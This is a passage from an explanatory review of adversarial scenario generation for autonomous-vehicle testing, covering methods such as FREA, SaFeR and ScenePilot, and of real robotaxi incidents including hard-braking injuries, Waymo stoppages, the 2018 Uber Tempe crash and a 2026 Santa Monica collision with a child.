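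Here $\pi$ is any way of driving the ego vehicle from state $s$. The function $h$ is −1 while every other vehicle is more than 10 cm away, and 18 otherwise. $V$ is therefore the value of $h$ at the worst moment of the best possible drive, and the region contains every state where $V$ is zero or less.

The region resembles the states outside a backward reachable set, but its formula takes the other vehicles' behavior from data instead of assuming an opponent that tries to cause a crash. From a state inside the region, a collision can be avoided if the other vehicles behave as they do in the data, but perhaps not if one of them is trying to cause a crash.

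Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $V$ from 300,000 samples of simulated driving, a third of them with an unrestricted adversary. Because the drivers in the data were imperfect, the training penalized underestimates of safety nine times as heavily as overestimates, which pulled the estimate toward the value of the best available action. The estimates still varied with the training settings, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to limited data.

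The adversary then learns to reach a point on the ego vehicle's planned route, with a penalty for hitting other traffic. It earns the reward for reaching that point only while the ego vehicle is inside the region and will still be there at the next step. Otherwise, the training favors actions that make a collision avoidable again.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the same planner drove against each adversary. KING is an older method that Chen and colleagues adapted to their setup:

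| Adversary | Collisions, first town | Collisions, second town |
|---|---|---|
| KING, unrestricted | 76.7% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, unrestricted | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 24.3% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% |

FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic, though fewer than the unrestricted adversary. The drop in collisions is partly a result of the method's design, which makes the adversary back off before a crash becomes inevitable.

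FREA gives a fairer measure of the car than an unrestricted adversary does, because its collision rates depend less on which planner it trained against. In the first town, an unrestricted adversary trained against one planner hit that planner in 36 percent of runs and a second planner in 61 percent. When trained against the second planner instead, it hit the first in 26 percent and the second in 45 percent. FREA's rates hardly changed, from 4 and 10 percent to 5 and 9 percent.

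### SaFeR's realism limit

An avoidable attack can still be absurd. One of FREA's adversaries missed the ego vehicle and then reversed toward it for a second attempt. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, therefore added a limit on how unusual the adversary's driving may be. Twice a second, their program goes through these steps:

1. A model trained on recorded traffic assigns a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate.
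2. The program keeps the 20 most likely combinations.
3. From those that leave the ego vehicle a way out, it picks the one that brings the adversary closest.
4. If none leaves a way out, it picks the one with the lowest estimated violation.

Cui and colleagues tested each generator twice on 1,000 recorded scenes. In the first test, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path without reacting, so a high collision rate meant a serious threat. In the second, a planner that could react drove the ego vehicle. They included *Adv-BMT* (2025), a generator built to produce collisions:

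| Generator | Collisions without reaction | Scenes the reacting planner solved |
|---|---|---|
| *Adv-BMT* | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The realism limit needs careful tuning. Restricting the adversary to its 10 most likely moves cut the collision rate when the tested car did not react to 20.3 percent. Allowing 100 moves raised that rate only to 80.5 percent and made the adversary's speeds much less like those of real drivers.

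Cui and colleagues conclude that most of the collisions from *Adv-BMT* were theoretically unavoidable, but their test doesn't establish this, because a planner may crash by driving badly even when escape is possible. They also didn't retrain a car on SaFeR's scenes.

### ScenePilot and retraining

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for situations where a car could physically avoid a collision but the tested software does not. They object that FREA's region depends on a particular driving program. The region is defined over every way of driving, so the objection applies only to the estimate of it, which FREA learns from the driving of a few programs.

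ScenePilot instead calculates a physical score from the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The calculation leaves out response time, assumes maximum braking and allows for some sideways escape. A small neural network predicts how close the tested car is to a collision, and the adversary tries to maximize this risk. If the physical score is below a threshold or about to fall below it, the adversary must restore the score instead. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training. With the threshold between 0 and 0.1, 37.6 percent of runs ended in a collision, and at 0.35 none did.

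Even this physical limit depends on how hard the ego vehicle is assumed to brake. Ruan and colleagues set the maximum at 3 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) stops in 37.5 m, compared with 14 m at 8 m/s². ScenePilot may therefore reject situations that an ordinary car could handle by braking hard.

Across eight types of situation, ScenePilot made three learned driving policies crash in 89.3 percent of runs, compared with 83.1 percent for ChatScene, the next-best method. These policies were weak, however. Each received only four numbers as input, which included nothing about other traffic except whether a vehicle was in front. In left turns across oncoming traffic, three stronger systems crashed in 11 to 16 percent of ScenePilot's cases.

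Ruan and colleagues then retrained one of the weak policies separately for each type of situation, using scenes from eight routes, and tested it on two others:

| Training | Average crash rate | Lane changes | Obstacle on a straight road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 85.4% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| ChatScene | 13.4% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| ScenePilot | 7.2% | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from driving less. Ruan and colleagues warn that retraining for too long can produce a "degenerate stopping strategy," so they chose the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30 percent of the route. Most encounters with the adversary come after the 30 percent mark, so a car that reached an encounter and then stopped permanently could still qualify. An overall score that combines collisions, traffic violations, progress and smoothness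 rose from 0.525 to 0.898, but they don't report progress or comfort separately after retraining.

### Does training on unavoidable crashes cause caution?

Two experiments bear directly on the claim that unavoidable crashes make a car too cautious, and neither supports it. Chen and colleagues trained a policy against three kinds of traffic and then tested it in ordinary traffic. In the first town, the results were:

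| Trained against | Collisions | Time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 68 s |
| Unrestricted adversary | 17% | 66 s |
| FREA | 3% | 75 s |

The car trained against the unrestricted adversary drove slightly faster than the one trained with FREA and crashed more often. The FREA car's extra caution may have been worthwhile, but its safety benefit did not carry over to the second town, where all three cars crashed in 39 or 40 percent of runs.

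Mei and colleagues compared training on recorded traffic, on an unrestricted adversary and on an adversary adjusted to leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid a collision. In ordinary traffic, the crash rates were 18.7, 16.0 and 14.8 percent, respectively, and the cars completed 73.7, 75.7 and 77.8 percent of their routes. Training with the adjusted adversary gave the best results, though its crash rate differed from that of unrestricted training by less than the variation between training runs. Unrestricted training did not reduce route completion compared with recorded traffic, but this was a mild test because only about 4 percent of the unrestricted adversary's candidate attacks were unavoidable. The share in training may have been higher, since the adversary selects the candidates most likely to cause a collision.

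*Adv-BMT* also reports that training on its collisions improved results in both normal and adversarial tests, even though Cui and colleagues' planner could solve only a third of its scenes. The claim about caution therefore remains a conjecture. ScenePilot gives the clearest warning of paralysis, even though its scenes are supposed to be solvable.

A more likely cause is that stopping often counts as a solution. FREA's region requires only that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision, so it includes scenes in which the vehicle must stop and never move again. Mei and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling an attack solvable only if an expert program, given every other vehicle's future movements, avoids a collision and completes at least 85 percent of the route.

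### A sudden stop under three limits

An adversary can be limited to avoidable collisions, likely behavior or lawful behavior. The choice matters when, for example, the car ahead stops suddenly. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle needs half a second to respond, it must keep a gap of at least 10 m to avoid a collision.

An avoidability limit allows the sudden stop if the gap is 15 m but not if it is 5 m. A limit based on ordinary driving will probably rule it out at either distance, because recordings contain so few emergency stops. SaFeR's adversary can never brake harder than 5 m/s². A limit based on crash data might allow the stop. *RCG* (2025) takes this approach by modeling its adversaries on the structure of real crashes. A legal limit allows the stop at both distances if the driver ahead has a good reason, such as a child in the road.

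The limits also give different results for a driver who crosses a solid line to pull in far ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle can avoid a collision, but the maneuver is unlawful, and whether it counts as likely depends on how often the recorded drivers did it. FREA's adversary crossed a solid yellow line in one attack because its software had no map.

### Crashes that begin with the car's own mistake

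Limiting simulated adversaries to avoidable collisions can hide the ego vehicle's earlier mistakes. If the ego vehicle is following 5 m behind a car that brakes fully, it cannot avoid a collision, but it could have kept a larger gap. A test that discards this crash as unavoidable does not penalize the ego vehicle for tailgating.

FREA and SaFeR are especially open to this objection because they check at every step whether the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision. When it can't, both steer the adversary toward making the collision avoidable again, even if the ego vehicle caused the problem. An ego vehicle that tailgates could therefore face a less aggressive adversary than one that keeps its distance.

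Checking avoidability from the start of the scene removes much of the difficulty. Mei and colleagues do this when they prepare their generator, before any car trains on its attacks. Their expert drives each candidate scene in full, and they train the generator to favor attacks that the expert can handle. An attack can therefore count as solvable even if a worse driver would reach a point where a collision is unavoidable. The check doesn't help when the ego vehicle starts too close to another car.

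Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, search for dangerous starting positions instead of dangerous maneuvers. Their program chooses where one vehicle begins and where it is heading, and ordinary driving software controls it from then on. The program receives its full reward only for collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, and it is penalized if the two cars collide within the first second. Across 12 combinations of driving software, it substantially increased the rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault.

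Limiting tests to crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault keeps the tailgating crash, but the rule for assigning fault is crude. Wu and colleagues blame the ego vehicle whenever its front edge hits something while it is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. This rule blames it for hitting a car that cut in too close to avoid, but not for a sideswipe caused by its own lane change.

Testers could also score the ego vehicle's position before anything goes wrong. They could measure how often it follows more closely than a chosen safe distance while everyone else drives normally, which would expose tailgating even if the car ahead never braked. They could not require it to always have an escape from every possible opponent, since a car in the middle lane of a highway never does.

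## Robotaxis that brake hard or stop in traffic

Public crash reports, recall filings and injury logs describe what a robotaxi did, but they rarely state what its software assumed other people might do. In a simulation, engineers know exactly which actions the adversary may take. A robotaxi may brake hard because its software assumes a cyclist might ride into its path, because it detects an object that isn't there, or because one of its systems fails. It may stop in traffic because it is waiting for a remote employee to answer a question. Assuming a smaller set of possible actions by other people would help only in the case of the cyclist.

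### Injured test drivers

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reviewed US Occupational Safety and Health Administration data on workplace injuries to test drivers, who sit behind the wheel while the software drives. Sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox cars caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking.

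In at least three of the Transdev cases, the vehicle braked for no clear reason, and the software may have perceived an obstacle that did not exist. Zoox's drivers described abrupt stops for road debris that wasn't there. In other cases, an internal problem shut down the whole self-driving system, causing the car to stop suddenly. Changing the adversary set would not fix these false detections and internal faults.

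In one case that did involve other people, a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work, according to SlashGear. If the children really were in the way, the car would have had to brake even under a narrow adversary set, though perhaps earlier and more gently. BGR mentions a driver in Phoenix who missed more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. This may be the same incident, in which case its cause is uncertain.

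Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said it takes injuries seriously, hard braking is sometimes necessary, and the injuries were minimal compared with the miles driven. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* links the rise in injuries to a rise in test miles, so the injury count alone doesn't show that the software got worse. But Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

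### Motorcyclists behind Zoox cars

On April 24, 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the car. Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Zoox (2025) gave this account to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Both riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

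NHTSA investigated Zoox from May 10, 2024, to March 31, 2025, and concluded that its cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In March 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles, whose software it had already updated. It told NHTSA that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences minor, and that neither had recurred.

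The Las Vegas crash comes closest to showing an adversary set that was too large. Shepardson and Sophia (2025) reported that the software could overreact when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Such a cyclist could physically ride out in front of the car, but most would wait. But Zoox has not said which movements the software was guarding against, and the software may instead have miscalculated the cyclist's position or speed.

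The San Francisco crash also involved a prediction about another person, but here the car's response was wrong too. If a motorcycle is 10 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s, the rider has two seconds to get past. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the rider has only 1.2 seconds. Braking is a sensible default when the threat is ahead, but it increases the danger from a vehicle behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this error by making the vehicle behind responsible for the following distance.

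### Cruise's 7,632 hard stops

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had the same trouble with road users approaching from behind. NHTSA began investigating on December 12, 2022, after three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car had braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly. All three cars had safety drivers.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that the agency examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. That is one crash for about every 760 hard-braking events, but NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration without judging whether the braking was appropriate, and many of the stops may have prevented a collision.

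Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its US cars on August 9, 2024, and NHTSA closed the case 11 days later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes of the braking:

- The software wrongly predicted the path of a road user close behind.
- Its sensors became less precise because the other road user was so close.
- It reacted mistakenly to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

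Of these causes, only the wrong prediction is clearly about other people's conduct. The loss of precision is a sensing problem, and the perceived risk ahead could be either. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to these causes but did not break them down by cause, so the total doesn't show how often an excessive assumption about others led to a crash.

Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and presented data in which its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That comparison may understate the danger of each stop. When a human brakes for a child or a stopped truck, the driver behind can often see the same hazard and prepare to brake too, but the driver behind a robotaxi can't see a threat that exists only in its software.

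Predictions can also be too narrow. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) traces the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h). When a car pulled slowly out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could keep predicting with high confidence that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path on that basis. By the time the prediction proved wrong, the robotaxi could no longer avoid a collision. Braking less readily would not have helped, because the software had not allowed for the possibility that the other car would stop.

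### Dark signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power failure that affected 130,000 customers at one point put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo cars sat stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)).

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some asked a remote employee to confirm it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. If staff can answer 100 requests an hour and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 cars an hour. A precaution that delays one car by a few seconds on a normal day can therefore block many streets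 when a whole fleet needs it at once.

The main reported cause was thus a wait for remote help. An assumption about cross traffic may have prompted some of the requests, since a driver at a traffic light that is out has to judge whether others will take their turn. Waymo does not describe how its software decided when to ask for help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

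Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It also announced an update that would give the cars information about power outages so they could cross dark signals "more decisively."

### When the stop is the hazard

NHTSA had also looked at Cruise cars that became immobilized, and found no crash or injury in the incidents it reviewed. It added that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops. For example, in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it wasn't qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it safely. The fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers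 complained of back pain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the crash, along with two other stoppages that spring.

Robotaxis stopped in San Francisco again in July and November. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) and The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* cover the July stoppage. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) covers the one in November.

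| Stoppage in 2026 | Reported cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Miami, March | Construction led the car to the edge of its service area | Blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes; others swerved around it |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, April | Apparent shutdown of the whole service | Cars stopped across the city, even on freeways; several crashes seem to have followed |
| Waymo, San Francisco, July 4 | Heavy traffic after fireworks; some cars ran out of power | Dozens of cars stranded and some towed; no reported injuries |
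| Waymo, San Francisco, November | Flooded streets | Several cars stalled in traffic |

None of these reports links the stoppage to what the cars expected other people to do. In the July case, the cars might have taken longer to leave and used more power if they waited for a clear gap in the crowd.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected similar incidents to argue that stopping is a poor general response to uncertainty. They criticize the minimal risk condition, the state an automated car should reach when it can no longer drive safely. To reach it, a car typically slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. This makes the car less likely to hit something, but it assumes that everyone else can cope with a stationary vehicle.

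The most serious Waymo-style failure in their table of 11 incidents happened in Austin in 2026, when a robotaxi stalled in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over in places where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

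The table is weaker evidence about stopping than its title suggests. In four of the 11 incidents the problem was a car moving, for example driving away from police officers, and a fifth involved a food delivery vehicle. Tandon and colleagues label each incident as a failure of perception, planning or control based on public reports, not the cars' logs. A label such as "planning" doesn't show whether the car stopped because it assumed too much about others or because it had no good rule for choosing where to stop.

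The Munich group's fail-safe maneuver has to end somewhere the car can safely remain, which rules out a freeway lane. Whether a stopped car should stay put or move can also depend on what has just happened. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car stopped with a wheel on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. Two years earlier, a Cruise car stopped on top of a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

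### Rear-end crashes and the safety record

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, a difference of 841 crashes. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82 percent fewer injury crashes with motorcycles, the type of vehicle that ran into the braking Zoox cars.

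An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). For injury crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, the difference is now too large to dismiss, although *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers "We Don't Know."

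Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement. In data through December 2025, Waymo had 57 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 44 percent fewer than the expected 102. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 15 percent of the benchmark's. Their share was higher because other crashes fell even further, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more prone to them.

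A better comparison separates the striking car from the car in front. Each two-car rear-end crash has one of each, so an average human driver would be in front in about 51 of the 102 expected crashes. If Waymo's cars were in front in nearly all of their 57 crashes, other drivers ran into them about as often as they run into anyone else. This estimate is rough, because the data don't separate the two roles and a taxi stops at the curb more often than a private car. It suggests that hard braking has not caused a large excess of rear-end injuries, and that Waymo's lower total comes from not hitting the car ahead, with little or no improvement in avoiding hits from behind.

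Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars hit at high speed | 1 |

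Excessive caution probably didn't cause most of the 24 crashes at signs and lights, where any driver would have stopped. It could have contributed to some of the 19 in which the car was moving or yielding. The review identifies only two possible cases of phantom braking, or braking for a threat that isn't there. In one, the car had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle," which may not have existed. Many of the 78 crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars contributed, it was almost always by being too cautious.

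However, a robotaxi can help cause a crash for which another driver is blamed. Suppose a robotaxi and a car 15 m behind it are both traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the driver behind takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 7 m and the cars don't collide. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at about 8 m/s. The police might blame the driver behind for following too closely, but gentler braking by the robotaxi would have prevented the crash. Whether the robotaxi should have braked gently depends on what was in front of it, which crash counts don't record.

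Crash data also miss much of the harm that excessive caution can do. They don't include a hard stop that gives a passenger whiplash without a collision. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the one in which the pickup truck fell from US 101, because police data for human drivers leave them out too.

Company logs could provide better evidence if they recorded what the software predicted at each hard stop and what the other person then did. Even then, a high share of unnecessary stops would not prove that the adversary set was too large, because the rare but deadly movements a car prepares for usually don't happen. Researchers would still need to determine whether the car could have prepared for them with less braking.

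### Assertive cars and pedestrians who know they will stop

Waymo has responded to complaints about hesitation by changing how its cars drive, and the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that they had become more assertive in ordinary city traffic. This could mean that the software now relies on others to yield more often, which would shrink the adversary set, or that the car accelerates faster into gaps the software already classified as safe. The update after the power failure was a different kind of change, since its stated purpose was to give cars information about outages. No published before-and-after comparison of hard stops and crashes isolates the effect of any of these changes.

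Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) modeled a street crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both do badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians now hesitate partly because a human driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that an automated car will stop, they can safely step out in front of it. Millard-Ball expected this to favor neighborhoods built around walking, and to slow automated cars so much in cities that fewer people might want them.

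A simple calculation shows the incentive. Let $g$ be the value of crossing now instead of waiting, $L$ the cost of being hit, and $p$ the chance that the car fails to stop. Stepping out pays if

$$(1-p)\,g>p\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as the wait, the pedestrian should step out only when $p$ is below about 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks one human driver in a thousand is looking at a phone will wait for a human driver but may walk out in front of a robotaxi.

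Field evidence since then shows that automated cars struggle with yielding, but not whether pedestrians exploit them. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting Problem*, studied publicly uploaded videos of Waymo and Tesla cars. Some cars failed to yield, and others failed to go when someone yielded to them. Crash reports can't show whether pedestrians exploit the cars either, because nobody files a report when a pedestrian steps out and crosses safely. To find out, observers would have to compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count as residents get used to the robotaxis.

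If Millard-Ball is right, a robotaxi's caution could enlarge the adversary set by encouraging people to step out in front of it. If that became common, it would clearly be reasonably foreseeable in IEEE's sense. Designers would then have to prepare for it more often, and the cars would yield even more.

Assertive driving might interrupt this cycle without making the car less able to stop. A robotaxi that creeps forward at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 30 cm, but it looks less likely to wait than a stationary one. The effect may fade once pedestrians learn that the creeping car always stops too.

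## Crashes and failures outside the assumptions

Making a car brake less often is safe only if it still brakes for real threats. Uber's self-driving division tried to suppress needless braking in its test cars. In March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, without braking for her.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software was approaching in the right-hand lane, with a test driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

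| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the woman | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
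| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; the software declares an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
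| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | – | The test driver turns the steering wheel |

The slight loss of speed had nothing to do with the woman. The SUV was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection.

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction in which she was walking.

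According to the NTSB, the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. The adversary set for this object therefore omitted the ordinary possibility that she would keep walking.

That omission was foreseeable. The median beside the crash site had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath. It also had four signs forbidding people to cross, which suggests that the city expected some to try. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet (150 m) of the road, though a concert nearby probably raised the number. The ten-year crash history for that stretch listed no pedestrian injuries, so a designer who relied on crash records would have missed the danger.

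### How a remedy for false alarms removed a defense

Uber's software handled emergencies in three steps:

1. It declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³.
2. It then suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the test driver took over. No alarm told the driver that this second had begun.
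3. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften an impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. The worry had some basis, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

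When the software declared the emergency, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact. The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what braking from that moment would have achieved:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the woman |
|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowing, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 30 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 18 mph |
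| 9 m/s² at once, about the most that the SUV and the road allowed | Stops about 1.6 m short |

The last two rows are optimistic, since real brakes take a moment to build up force, but they still show that the delay was only part of the problem. Without the delay, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The third step ruled out even that much braking, because no braking within the limits could prevent the collision. Each rule makes sense for a false alarm, when any hard braking is a mistake, but with a real pedestrian ahead, the rules made the car do the least when the danger was greatest.

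The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

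The only fallback was the test driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

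A full worst-case design would almost certainly have prevented this crash, because it would have allowed from the start for the object moving into the SUV's lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 74 m away and could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s². But the software had not identified the object as a person, so a worst-case design would have had to slow down for every unidentified object near the road, which would have brought back the false alarms in a milder form. A much smaller change would probably have been enough. If the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and assumed only that she would keep the same speed and direction, it would have predicted the collision seconds earlier.

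### A child behind a stopped SUV in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h) past five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, hurried through the gap between it and the large SUV in front, and entered the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

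Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that, according to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the robotaxi and the modeled driver both brake at 8 m/s², the difference in impact speed means the robotaxi started braking about a quarter of a second sooner.

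A quarter of a second matters a great deal at such short range, and it probably spared the girl a worse injury. But Waymo compared the car with a human driver in the same situation, apparently already traveling at 17 mph, so the comparison measures how fast the car reacted, not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. On January 28, NHTSA opened an investigation into that question, including whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school.

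### Whether 17 mph was too fast

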